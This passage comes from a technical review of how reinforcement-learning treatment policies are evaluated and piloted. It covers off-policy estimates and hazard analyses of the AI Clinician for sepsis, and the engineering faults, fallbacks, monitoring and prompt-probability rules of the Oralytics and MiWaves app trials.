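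Komorowski and colleagues reply that the estimate for a no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. The AI policy differs because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the AI Clinician scored well by leaving patients untreated, but it also implies that the method can give a lethal policy a high score. Importance sampling should correct for differences in severity by giving extra weight to the rare very sick patients who went untreated. It failed here, either because there were no such patients or because the states did not separate the very sick from the less sick. Either problem could also affect the estimate for the AI policy.

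The reply also addresses the worry about rare actions. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions in the training data matched the recommended action. But in the other 237, nearly a third, 5% or fewer did. Even 5% is low, because at that rate one match multiplies a patient's weight by about 20 and two matches multiply it by almost 400.

Some of the criticism was weaker. Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the results with their own model and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues object that this leaves out one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all, and that results from a different model on different patients are weak evidence about theirs. They are also right that odd recommendations from Jeter's model for one patient prove nothing about the AI Clinician. They accept that four-hour steps are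 "quite coarse" and describe the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, a much more cautious tone than that of the 2018 announcement.

### Newer estimates from old records

Recent sepsis studies still have the same shortage of usable records, though some now report it openly. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee (2026) evaluated a language-model treatment policy on 500 patients held back from training. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight, even after Lee capped the ratio at each step at 20, which affected 47% of the ratios. For another policy in the comparison, a single patient carried nearly all the weight. Lee therefore presents these figures as context on a difficulty that all such studies share and does not base the evaluation on them.

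*EHR-MPC* (2026) uses per-decision importance sampling. Each step's reward is based on the change in an organ-failure score, so weighting it requires only the ratios up to that step, and more patients contribute to the estimates of early rewards. The paper also caps each ratio at 10. The cap makes the estimate steadier but biased, since a patient who should count 50 times counts only 10. Extreme weights are still possible, because ten capped ratios multiplied together can reach ten billion.

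Another approach, fitted Q evaluation, avoids multiplying ratios. Analysts train a model to predict the total future reward after each action, on the assumption that the policy under test makes all the later decisions. They do this by repeatedly fitting

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the policy would take in the next state. Every record contributes. The weakness is that the model has to guess wherever doctors rarely did what the policy recommends, and it may not be obvious from the result how much of it is guesswork.

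*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how such an estimate can mislead even with a large dataset. The study learned a policy for choosing drugs to prevent blood clots from the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the patients, fewer than 100 people, so Rhee relied on fitted Q evaluation. With a reward that combined disability after three months with a penalty for early deterioration, the policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 reward units (p = 0.0002). The E-value was above 18, compared with 1.46 in OVISS, and would have reassured most readers.

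Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29). The first reward had mostly reflected how ill patients were before treatment. Rhee estimates that the correction may also remove about a quarter of a real treatment effect, but that is too little to explain the three-quarter drop in the advantage. The comparison comes from one registry and a problem with only two decision points, so the size of the drop may be different in sepsis.

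The study ends with a six-step checklist that includes fitted Q evaluation, a check of how well the data support the policy, tests for confounding in the reward, and a comparison with methods outside reinforcement learning. Rhee notes that three highly cited papers, including the AI Clinician paper, do not report fitted Q evaluation. Some researchers instead read a policy's value directly from the Q-values learned in training. In Rhee's runs, this gave values 5 to 131 times larger than fitted Q evaluation did.

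An average can also hide a minority of patients for whom a policy works badly. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of results under a policy, and on sepsis data its estimates were more stable than those of an earlier method that used a fixed set of quantiles. This is a gain for safety, where the worst results matter most, but the method still depends on what the records contain.

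It may be more productive to restrict the policy than to keep improving the estimator. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) did this for drugs that remove excess fluid, using 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan. The policy makes one decision a day for up to eight days, with 60 states and two actions. In 36 states, where neither action appeared to affect the outcome much, it leaves the decision to doctors. In 22 states it recommends what most doctors already do, and in the other two it departs clearly from practice. Among patients for whom it did so, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

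Confounding could still explain that result, but the claim is specific enough to test in a trial, and a clinician can look at two states and judge whether the advice makes sense. The study also used its method to estimate mortality under the doctors' own policy, a simple check that any team could copy. The estimated and observed mortality were both 6.2%.

None of these methods can correct for a reason for treatment that nobody recorded. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines cases where doctors stop vasopressors because the patient is moving to comfort care. In the records, this looks the same as stopping them because the patient has recovered, and the study reports that a standard measure of prediction error does not detect a policy that has learned to copy the pattern. The AI Clinician team had tried to remove such patients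 by excluding those who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the record, and died within the next 24 hours. This rule would not exclude a dying patient who never received vasopressors.

Agreement between several estimators is only mildly reassuring, because they use the same records and share the same assumptions. Zhao recommends treating this agreement as a diagnostic and reporting the effective sample size and simple clinical baselines alongside it.

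### Searching for dangerous recommendations

A hazard analysis is a narrower test. Experts write down situations in which almost any doctor would call a certain action dangerous, and the team counts how often the policy recommends that action in those situations. No one has to estimate what would have happened to the patient.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to build the AI Clinician, carried out such an analysis of it in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They followed a safety engineering method in which developers identify hazards, turn them into requirements for the model, and then test and adjust the model against those requirements. They defined four scenarios, in which the fluid or vasopressor dose was probably much too low or much too high. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure, and central venous pressure, measured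 near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous action | How often doctors took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluids of 20 mL per hour or less | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
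| C | Blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluids | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| D | Blood pressure of 75 or more, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid, and central venous pressure of 15 or more | Fluids above 240 mL per hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

In total, Festor and colleagues counted 21,489 hazardous decisions by doctors among 984,269 data points, or 2.2%. (The rows of the table add up to 22,489, so either some decisions met two definitions or one of the figures is wrong.) The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. The team then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a value chosen by trial and error. The new version would have made 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors and about 6% fewer than the original policy.

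The comparison between the doctors and the original policy is more informative, because nobody had trained that policy to avoid these four scenarios. It did slightly better than the doctors overall, although the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. The result for the retrained policy is much weaker evidence, because the team penalised the model for four specific actions and then counted the same actions in the same training records. A fall in the count shows that the penalty changed the policy, but not that the policy became safer in general. A stronger test would use other hospitals' patients and hazards that were not in the penalty, such as one that Festor and colleagues mention, giving a rapid dose of fluid to a patient with congestive heart failure.

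Many hazardous recommendations also remained, perhaps because the penalty was too small. If survival is worth +100 and death −100, the difference is 200 points, so a program will accept a 30-point penalty whenever it estimates that the hazardous action raises the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. With sparse data, that estimate will sometimes be wrong. Zhao advises against representing firm clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because the program can still choose an excluded action if it expects enough benefit. A rule that blocks hazardous actions outright would reduce the number of such recommendations to zero.

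Whether zero is the right target depends on the definitions. Doctors took the action in scenario A more than half the time, so it is unlikely to have always been a mistake. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate than others, and suggest that doctors may have tolerated a low reading in someone who was otherwise fairly well. Some were probably dying patients whom the exclusion rule had missed. In scenario B, a doctor may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain kinds of brain haemorrhage. A hazard list therefore needs exceptions, and some of these depend on information that is not in the program's data.

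The study reports that retraining reduced performance only slightly. The estimated value was 99.5 for the original policy and 90 for the retrained one, compared with 0 for the doctors. These figures don't make sense as forecasts. On the original scale of −100 to +100, a value of 99.5 would mean that at most about one patient in 400 dies. With the original discount factor, even that death rate would not produce 99.5, because a survivor with a 14-step record earns only about 88 points. A value of 0 for the doctors would mean that about half of their patients died, when the real figure was around one in five. Both ends of the interquartile range for the original policy are 99.5, which is what bootstrapping produces when a few survivors have nearly all the weight.

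The study may have used a different scale or discount, but readers would then need to know how the scores translate into deaths to tell whether 90 is good. The claim that the constraints barely affected performance should be set aside because it relies on these scores, but the counts of hazardous decisions don't depend on them.

### What simulated patients can add

With simulated patients, researchers can follow the policy's own advice for many steps and observe the results, which no patient record allows. The usefulness of this test depends on what the simulator is based on. For insulin, researchers have simulators based on the physiology of glucose, such as the one Frost and colleagues used. Festor and colleagues point out that no simulator of that quality exists for sepsis.

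Sepsis simulators are therefore mostly models learned from patient records. Komorowski and colleagues used the AI Clinician's own table of transitions as a simulator, generating 2.5 million virtual patients treated as doctors would treat them. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and predicted average record length was 14.51 steps, against 14.42.

This is a good check that the program summarised the records correctly, but it does not test the AI policy, because the virtual doctors behaved like the real ones. The AI policy would do very well in the same simulator, but that result would be circular, because the team chose the policy for scoring best in that table. The simulator would also repeat any flukes in the table, such as a rare dose whose few recipients all happened to survive. *EHR-MPC* replaces the table with a generative model that produces a "digital twin" of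 each patient. This model can describe patients in much more detail, but it still learns the effects of treatment from doctors' past choices, so it has the same confounding.

Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for predicting benefit. Researchers can delay a laboratory result by six hours, remove the blood-pressure signal, or start with a patient far sicker than most in the data. They can then check whether the policy swings between high and low doses from one step to the next, or keeps adding fluid to a patient who has already had ten litres. If the policy does something dangerous in a plausible simulated case, developers have a reason to fix it even if the simulator is crude. Finding no dangerous behaviour is less informative, because the policy may have faults in situations that the simulator cannot produce. Zhao suggests varying the assumptions about patients, staffing and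 unrecorded confounders to find the range of conditions in which the policy remains acceptable.

Researchers can also test doctors in a simulated ward. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* did this using deliberately unsafe advice, though such tests mainly examine how people respond to a system.

### Shadow mode, and the missing results

A policy can fail in a new setting before the quality of its advice matters, because the data it needs may not be available. The AI Clinician learned from American patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Its developers acknowledged that it sometimes used laboratory results that doctors would not yet have had, because the records show when the blood was sampled, not when the result came back. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues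 (2025) examined whether the AI Clinician could be used earlier, in the emergency department, where it was unclear whether the available data would be adequate.

Shadow mode tests directly whether a system can handle current patients' data. XP1, the AI Clinician's shadow-mode study at two London hospital trusts, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. According to the official summary, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, the team would compare the AI's recommendations with doctors' decisions. In a later stage, they would show clinicians the recommendations to see whether they found the tool acceptable.

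According to the registry entry for XP1, the team would record what percentage of the essential data fields were available around the clock, how long the system took to respond, and how often it froze or dropped out. Senior doctors who were not treating the patient would say what dose they would give, both before and after seeing the AI's dose. Asking twice is sensible because it separates the doctors' own judgment from the AI's influence on it. The doctors would also rate the AI's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The target was 15 participants.

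A study like this can find missing data, wrong units, slow responses and plainly dangerous doses. It is much less useful for judging whether unusual advice is right. To improve on current practice, the AI Clinician must sometimes recommend something different from what experienced doctors would choose, so a dose rated "possibly too high" could be a mistake or an improvement. Shadow mode also does not test the policy in the situations that its own advice would create. Suppose the policy recommends a higher vasopressor dose at noon and the doctor keeps the lower one. At four o'clock the policy receives data from a patient on the lower dose, so even a long study cannot show how it would respond to the effects of the higher one.

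Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a study that was meant to come closer to real use, with the system running in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, three at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London Hospitals. The planned sample was 64 participants, including both patients and senior doctors. Patients had to be within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis and eligible for full treatment, which would have excluded the comfort-care cases that cause problems in the records. The aim was to establish feasibility before a large randomised trial.

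Public records do not confirm that XP2 took place. One version of its registry entry lists it as not yet enrolling. Another, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists its status as "unknown", with a planned start in February 2023, a planned finish at the end of June 2023 and no update since 28 February 2023. No results appear to have been published. The XP2 entry describes XP1 in the past tense, as a study that tested the system's safety on batches of patient data, but XP1's own entry still lists it as recruiting, and its results do not appear to be public either.

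The AI Clinician, the best-known learned policy for sepsis, has no published figures on how often its data arrived in time or how many of its doses doctors judged unsafe. The lack of published results is not evidence that it failed, because the studies may have had problems with funding, software or staff that were unrelated to the quality of its advice.

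## Can the system run as intended for a whole trial?

A learned policy can help patients only if data reach it in time and its decisions reach the patients, every day, for months. The planned studies of the AI Clinician would have measured this, but no figures have appeared. The Oralytics team has published much more, including a dated list of failures.

After the ten-person pilot, the main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The system made 140 decisions for each patient, or 11,060 in all. About five people joined every two weeks, so roughly 25 were in the trial at once.

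The trial tested the system under fairly favourable conditions. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that participants needed a smartphone with a data plan and Wi-Fi at home, and that the trial excluded people whose living situation was too erratic for consistent data collection. The registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*, gives an enrolment of 98, not 79. The ten pilot users may explain about half of the difference. Some of the others may have dropped out during set-up, because staff registered people only after their toothbrush had recorded a brushing session. A feasibility report should count anyone whose set-up fails, since the system did not work for them.

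### One day's data, from toothbrush to prompt

Sensors record each brushing session, and the data go to a commercial cloud service once the participant puts the toothbrush back in its dock. This transfer is the first step that can fail. Ghosh and colleagues report that poor docking and Bluetooth or Wi-Fi faults delayed some data. Other data were lost permanently because the toothbrush had no storage of its own.

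On Wednesday morning a scheduled job starts the RL service, the software that runs the learning algorithm. The service requests a list of current participants and their latest brushing and app data from the main controller, which coordinates the other parts of the system. It matches Tuesday's brushing to Tuesday's decisions and calculates the rewards. It then works out each person's current state and uses the policy to decide on each prompt. A request can fail at any of these steps, or the data can arrive in a form the program cannot read.

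The main controller collects the decisions, but the phone fetches them only when the participant next opens the app. Someone who does not open it on Wednesday gets prompts from an older set of decisions. So every morning the RL service draws up a schedule for the next 70 days. The first day's decisions use the person's current state. For the following 13 days, the service uses the current policy but carries forward the latest brushing average and assumes that the person has not opened the app. After that, each prompt has a fixed probability of 0.5.

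People fail to open the app much more often than the server crashes, and the effect on the prompts is the same. Someone who doesn't open the app for more than two weeks gets prompts by coin toss, and nothing the program learns in that time affects those prompts. These may be the people who most need well-timed prompts.

### Algorithm fidelity and the fallback methods

Trella and colleagues introduced the term algorithm fidelity for the requirement that an online learning algorithm in a trial protect participants and keep the data usable for later analysis. They distinguish it from system fidelity, which is whether all the parts work together, and participant fidelity, which is whether participants do things like keep their devices charged.

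Besides sending participants neither too many prompts nor too few, the system must correctly record the probability with which it sent each one. If analysts use inverse-probability weights to compare sending a prompt with not sending one, a prompt sent with probability 0.8 should get a weight of 1.25. If the database wrongly records the probability as 0.5, the prompt gets a weight of 2, and the comparison can be biased even though the participant received a sensible message.

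A fallback method is a procedure fixed in advance that takes over when the learned policy cannot run properly. Oralytics had three:

1. If a phone could not get a new schedule, it used the last one it had fetched.
2. If the RL service could not build a schedule in the normal way, it gave each prompt a probability of 0.5.
3. If data for learning were missing or malformed, the program stored what it had but left it out of the updates.

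During a fault, the second method uses a coin toss to decide whether to send a prompt. This is safe, and because the probability is known to be 0.5, analysts can keep those decisions in the analysis. Sending nothing would also be safe, but analysts would then have no prompts from those days to compare.

This works because either action is acceptable for any participant at any time. A random insulin dose would not be acceptable, so an insulin system would have to fall back on the hospital's ordinary dosing protocol or the clinician's judgment, and analysts would have to handle those periods separately.

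The third method can also bias the data. MiWaves, an app to help young adults cut down on cannabis, used a similar algorithm with 122 people for 30 days each in spring 2024. If participants travelled to another time zone and missed a check-in, the system skipped the tasks for that decision and the program received no data. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, this happened at fewer than 3% of decision points, so the team left the fault in place and excluded those points from learning. The loss is small, but it could skew the data if people use cannabis differently when they travel.

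### What failed during the trial

Trella and colleagues list 15 entries in their table of incidents that affected the Oralytics RL service. (Five carry dates in late 2024, after the trial had ended, and must belong to 2023.)

| Problem | Entries | Participants affected | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL service unavailable | 4 (16–17 November, 24–25 January) | 23 on each day in November, 24 on each day in January | Phones used the last schedule they had fetched |
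| RL service could not read its own database | 3 (30 October, 17 November, 21 February) | 1, 1 and 5 | Each prompt had a probability of 0.5 |
| App data missing or malformed | 8 (25–30 November, 15–16 December) | 1 on each day | The program left the data out of its updates |

The outages probably affected everyone in the trial at the time, but most participants would have noticed little, because someone who had opened the app the day before still had a schedule based on recent data. Neither outage fell on a Sunday, so the weekly updates should have gone ahead.

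The first two problems account for 101 participant-days (94 from the outages and 7 from the database) out of 79 × 70 = 5,530, or 1.8%. Adding the missing app data brings the total to 2.0%. By this measure the system worked as intended about 98% of the time, which is good for a new system with so many parts. But this measure does not count days when a participant did not open the app as problems.

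The run of missing app data in November began because, as more people joined, the RL service sent more requests per minute than the main controller would accept, and some replies came back empty. The ten-person pilot was unlikely to reveal this problem. A team can look for such faults beforehand by simulating the traffic from the largest number of participants it expects at once.

The table omits another failure from early in the trial. Staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The RL service was working, but the main controller had not waited long enough to collect everyone's schedule and had sent some people blank ones. Engineers fixed the problem the next business day. The fallback methods apparently did not help because the affected phones had received new schedules, even though they were blank.

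MiWaves had a more worrying fault of the same kind on its first day. Staff removed several fraudulent participants, but the RL service did not receive the change. Its list of participants no longer matched the real one, and one person received the decision meant for another. This does little harm with motivational messages, but an insulin system would give a patient someone else's dose. A fallback that starts only when a decision is missing would not prevent this, so the system has to check that each decision belongs to the right patient before anyone acts on it.

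### Red, yellow and green issues

Both teams sorted possible problems into three levels of severity.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Harms participants' experience or the usefulness of the data | A participant gets far too many prompts, or the database fails to save values | Fix immediately |
| Yellow | Stops the algorithm from learning or from using its latest policy | The RL service crashes, but phones still have a schedule | Fix, with less urgency |
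| Green | Needs documenting so that analysts can allow for it | Nobody has recorded how engineers repaired a crash | Complete the record |

A good fallback method can turn a red issue into a yellow one. The levels help engineers decide what to repair first, but they are a poor guide to how badly an issue affected participants. Trella and colleagues describe the blank schedules as a green issue, apparently because the fault lay outside the RL service, although some participants had no prompts scheduled. They class the mix-up in MiWaves as yellow, but both issues look red when judged by their effect on participants. A trial of a riskier treatment should grade incidents by what happened to the patient and record separately which component caused them.

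Most alerts in Oralytics went out automatically by email. Staff also reviewed a dashboard every day, and they checked for red issues by hand because the team had little time to write software before the trial. The rules for prompts were loose. An issue was red if a participant had received no prompts for seven days, or a prompt at every decision for seven days, so someone with a blank schedule could go a week without prompts before meeting the first rule. Staff caught the fault sooner because they reviewed the dashboard daily.

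MiWaves automated these checks and made them stricter. One alert was set to trigger if more than 80% of participants got a message at the same decision time, or if more than 80% got none. This can reveal a system-wide fault within hours. Others were set to trigger if any one person got messages at more than 80% of decision times over seven days, or got none at more than 80%.

Teams should allow for chance when setting such limits. Over seven days there are 14 decisions, so "more than 80%" means at least 12. If each decision had an even chance of sending a message, a participant would get at least 12 messages, or at most two, in about 1.3% of weeks. With 122 people over four weeks, a system that was working correctly would produce about six alerts. The MiWaves team reports that its checks never detected this kind of issue. Staff may not have counted chance alerts as issues, or the real probabilities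 may have made such weeks rarer, but a broken alarm would also explain the result. Before the trial, a team should feed the monitoring system some deliberately faulty schedules to check that the alarms go off.

### The data of seven participants

In spring 2024, while the Oralytics trial was still running, Trella and colleagues wrote that the RL algorithm had caused no red issues. After it ended, they reported that an engineering issue had caused the system to save the data of 7 of the 79 participants incorrectly, leaving the data unusable. Under the team's definition, failing to store data needed for the analysis is a red issue.

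Both statements can be true. The first covers only the period up to spring 2024, and the fault may have occurred or come to light later. It also covers only problems that the algorithm caused. The later paper does not attribute the fault to the algorithm, so it may have been in another component. The alarm may also have been unable to detect the fault. The Oralytics check looked for an error while saving data, but a database can accept a wrong value without producing one.

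The 2026 paper is also consistent with the loss. It reports that neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the permitted range, which is a narrower claim than that there were no red issues.

The loss amounts to 9% of participants and 980 decisions, far more than all the incidents in the table combined. If the wrong values went into the weekly updates, they also influenced the other participants' prompts, because a single model served everyone. A low number of alerts is therefore weak evidence that the data are sound, and a pilot should check the data directly.

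### What a pilot should record

For each decision, Oralytics stored the state, the action, its probability, the random seed used to select it, the policy version and the schedule that the action came from. It also stored the raw brushing measurements and each part of the reward. Researchers can use these records to reconstruct why a participant received a prompt on a particular evening.

Oralytics also kept separate records of the values its program had when it made a decision and the true values that became available later. An earlier deployment of HeartSteps, the walking app, did not. Its program used estimates when recent step counts had not arrived, and the real counts later overwrote them. According to Ghosh and colleagues, researchers could no longer reconstruct those decisions as a result.

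They also recommend recording the time on the participant's device, because data may reach the server late. Every change to the code needs a new version number. The MiWaves team assigned one when it corrected a bug that gave the algorithm the wrong time of day, so analysts can tell which decisions came from the faulty version.

The log should also record whether each message or piece of advice arrived, not just whether the program chose to send it. MiWaves stored when each message went out and when the participant tapped it. The log should also give the reason for any missing measurement. If a toothbrush sends no data on Tuesday evening, the person may not have brushed, or the data may have been lost. A program that treats both cases as no brushing could count a successful prompt as a failure.

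Researchers should test the log while the pilot is running. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams repeated each policy update from the stored data and compared the results with those of the live system. This is a strong check on the calculations, but it would not reveal values that were wrong when they entered the database. To find those errors, staff need an independent source, such as the toothbrush company's own count of brushing sessions, and they could check a few participants' records against it every week.

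### Which thresholds to set in advance

A team should decide before the pilot what performance would justify a larger trial. The limits in this table are illustrations for an app like Oralytics, not an established standard.

| Measure | Experience in Oralytics | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made by the current policy | Logged faults affected 1.8% of participant-days; unopened apps come on top | At least 90% |
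| Participants with usable data | 72 of 79 (91%) | At least 95% |
| Brushing data available by the next morning | Some delays and permanent losses | At least 95% of sessions |
| Time to recover from a fault | Two days for each outage; six days for one person's app data | No more than two days |

The first limit follows from the size of the later trial. Suppose the policy improves brushing compared with usual care but makes only a share s of the decisions, and the fallback is no better than usual care. The average benefit shrinks to s times its full size, and the trial needs about 1/s² times as many participants to detect it. That means 23% more participants when s = 0.9, which many teams could manage, and twice as many when s = 0.7. The count should include decisions from old schedules on phones whose owners had not opened the app.

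The pattern of missing data matters as much as the total. If 5% of sessions are missing at random, the trial loses a little precision. If most of the missing sessions come from a few people with poor Wi-Fi, the program learns little about those people, and the problem won't be visible in the average. The pilot should report each measure for the worst-served participants as well as for the whole group.

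The acceptable delay depends on how quickly the state changes. Oralytics can use last night's brushing to plan today's prompts. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes an app for reducing salt intake that aims to send reminders when a person is likely to open the app within the next 30 minutes. Day-old information would be much less useful for timing those reminders. For insulin, even a few hours' delay could make the advice dangerous, so the system should withhold a recommendation if the latest glucose reading is too old.

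The limit on recovery time should be shorter than the time the fallback remains acceptable. A phone running Oralytics can use an old schedule for two weeks before it starts choosing at random with even odds, so a two-day outage does little damage. A hospital insulin system might have to switch to the ordinary protocol within minutes, and staff would need to know immediately when this happens.

A short pilot may pass all these tests by luck. The RL service had two outages in a trial of about 43 weeks. At that rate, a four-week pilot has about an 83% chance of having none (e^(−2 × 4/43) ≈ 0.83). Recruiting more participants does not help much, because one crash affects everybody at once. A better test is to cause failures on purpose. Engineers can switch off the learning service for a day, block the sensor data or send a blank schedule, and then measure how long staff take to notice and what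 participants receive in the meantime.

### The second Oralytics trial

The team planned to start a second, randomised trial in spring 2025, but it was delayed and may not have begun yet. *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, describes a trial of 230 adults at three community dental providers in California. After a two-week run-in, half will receive the app's coaching for 19 weeks and half only standard instruction and feedback. Tundra Space's copy of the same entry, last updated on 23 December 2025, gives a start date of 1 January 2026 and lists the trial as enrolling by invitation, with completion expected in September 2027.

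This will be a harder test of the system. The algorithm will adjust the timing, frequency and content of the prompts, for nearly twice as long per person as in the first trial. Both groups will use the electronic toothbrush, so the software must collect data from everyone. If enrolment is quick, it could be handling more than 200 people at once, whereas the first trial reached its limit on data requests with about two dozen.

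## How does a trial limit what the policy may do?

A system can run without faults and still make bad decisions. Trial teams therefore restrict which actions the policy may choose, how strongly it may favour any one action and how quickly it may change. Each restriction prevents some mistakes, but most also limit the good the policy can do.

### Permitted actions, dose limits and approval

The simplest restriction is a short list of actions. The Oralytics policy decides only whether to send a prompt. If it decides to send one, the main controller picks a ready-made message at random. The messages fall into three categories: a gift for the participant, a gift to the participant's favourite charity, and questions and answers in the morning or feedback on brushing in the evening. Even if the policy learns badly, it cannot send anything else. But because it doesn't choose the message, it also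 cannot learn which category each participant responds to.

With drugs, the list of allowed actions has to change with the patient's condition. Trella and colleagues note that where an action can have side effects, the participant's current state determines which actions are available. An insulin program might be barred from raising the dose whenever the latest glucose reading is below 5 mmol/L. Barring an action is stricter than the penalties in the retrained AI Clinician.

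A dose limit does the same on a continuous scale. Suppose an insulin program may change the daily dose by at most 10% a day, and a patient on 20 units needs 40. Even if the program identifies the right dose at once, it will take eight days to reach it (20 × 1.1⁸ ≈ 43). With a limit of 20%, it will take four. The tighter limit protects better against an overdose but leaves the patient with high blood sugar for longer, and a team can calculate that delay before the trial. The log should record both the dose the program recommended and the dose after the limit, because a program that learns from the recommended dose when the patient received a smaller one will misjudge the drug's effect.

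The strictest arrangement is for a clinician to approve every action. In Oralytics, which sent prompts about toothbrushing, approving all 11,060 decisions at one minute each would have taken 184 hours of staff time. Approval also complicates the analysis. The program may recommend a dose with a known probability of 0.8, but the clinician does not accept or reject it at random, so analysts don't know the probability that the patient receives it. They can still measure the effect of recommending the dose.

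### How Oralytics calculates the chance of a prompt

Where both actions are acceptable, a team can let the policy choose and limit how strongly it leans. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out the rule in full. It starts with a linear model of the reward:

R = f(S)·α₀ + π f(S)·α₁ + (A − π) f(S)·β + noise

Here f(S) lists the four features of the state (time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and app use) and a constant 1. A is 1 if the program sends a prompt and 0 if it does not, and π is the probability that it sends one. The weights α₀ and α₁ describe how well the person would brush anyway. The weights β describe what a prompt adds, so f(S)·β is the expected gain in reward from prompting in that state. The gain is in seconds, because brushing quality is the time spent brushing minus the time spent pressing too hard, capped at 180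 seconds.

The model uses A − π instead of A because A − π averages zero in any given state. Errors in the model of ordinary brushing therefore tend not to distort the estimate of a prompt's effect.

Each Sunday the program combines its starting assumptions (the prior) with all the data so far to get a posterior, a probability distribution for the weights. The full calculation uses matrices, but the version with one unknown weight shows how it works:

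1/v = 1/v₀ + nπ(1 − π)/σ²

where v₀ is the variance of the prior, v the variance of the posterior, n the number of decisions and σ² the variance of the noise. The new estimate is an average of the prior estimate and the data's estimate, weighted by the two terms on the right. In Oralytics σ² was 3,878, and the prior for the constant part of a prompt's effect had a standard deviation of 17 seconds. If that were the only unknown and the program tossed a fair coin each time, the data would count as much as the prior after about 54 decisions. One person's 140 decisions would still leave a standard deviation of 9 seconds.

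The last step turns the posterior into a probability. For an advantage of x seconds, the program calculates

ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6/(1 + 3e^(−0.515x))

and then averages ρ(x) over the posterior for x. The curve runs from 0.2, when a prompt clearly does harm, to 0.8, when it clearly helps. It passes 0.5 at an advantage of about 2 seconds and reaches 0.69 at 5 seconds. If the posterior for the present state has a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 5, the program sends a prompt with a probability of about 0.61. Plain Thompson sampling would use 0.84, the probability that the advantage is above zero.

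The document gives two versions of this curve. In the text, the constant in the denominator is 3 and ρ(0) is given as 0.3, but the formula with that constant gives 0.35. The graph's caption uses 5, which does give 0.3. With either constant, the program sends few prompts once its estimates leave little doubt that they make no difference.

The smooth curve makes the policy more repeatable. Where a prompt has no effect, the probability of sending it never settles under plain Thompson sampling. The estimated effect stays near zero, and small chance variations in the data can push the probability towards 0 in one run of the trial and towards 1 in another. On a smooth curve the probability settles near ρ(0). *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) found, in simulations of Oralytics with 100 participants, that a smooth rule gave accurate confidence intervals and earned about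 as much reward as a rule that nearly always takes the action that looks best. Trella and colleagues also simulated a curve ten times steeper, which is closer to plain Thompson sampling. It improved average brushing by at most a quarter of a second per session, and they kept the gentler curve to give the later analysis more statistical power.

### What 28 to 112 prompts means

The bounds of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same effect as tossing a coin for 40% of decisions and leaving the other 60% to the algorithm. Over 140 decision times, a participant can expect between 28 and 112 prompts, whatever the algorithm learns. *reBandit* (2024) describes the algorithm used in the MiWaves cannabis trial, which has the same bounds.

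These are limits on averages. Someone whose probability of getting a prompt stays at 0.2 throughout will usually get between 19 and 37 prompts, and has a 4% chance of getting none in any given week (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04).

In the trial, the lower bound mattered more. According to Trella and colleagues, the middle half of the values for recent prompting ran from 20% to 45% of decision times. The program therefore usually sent prompts at fewer than half of decision times, and much of the time it was at or near the minimum.

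### A starting policy from nine people

An online policy with no prior information would begin almost at random. Oralytics began with a prior based on data from nine pilot participants. For each feature, the team kept the pilot's average effect if it was large enough compared with the noise. Otherwise, the team set the effect to zero and halved the standard deviation, which makes the program slower to move away from zero. The choice of halving was arbitrary, according to the document.

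Only one feature passed the test for predicting when prompts help, which was whether the person had opened the app the day before. Prompts appeared to add an average of 53 seconds more if they had. The median across the nine people was only 21 seconds, so a few of them account for much of that average. Because of this feature, the first participants in the main trial had a probability of just under 0.7 of being sent a prompt after a day when they opened the app, and just under 0.5 after a day when they did not.

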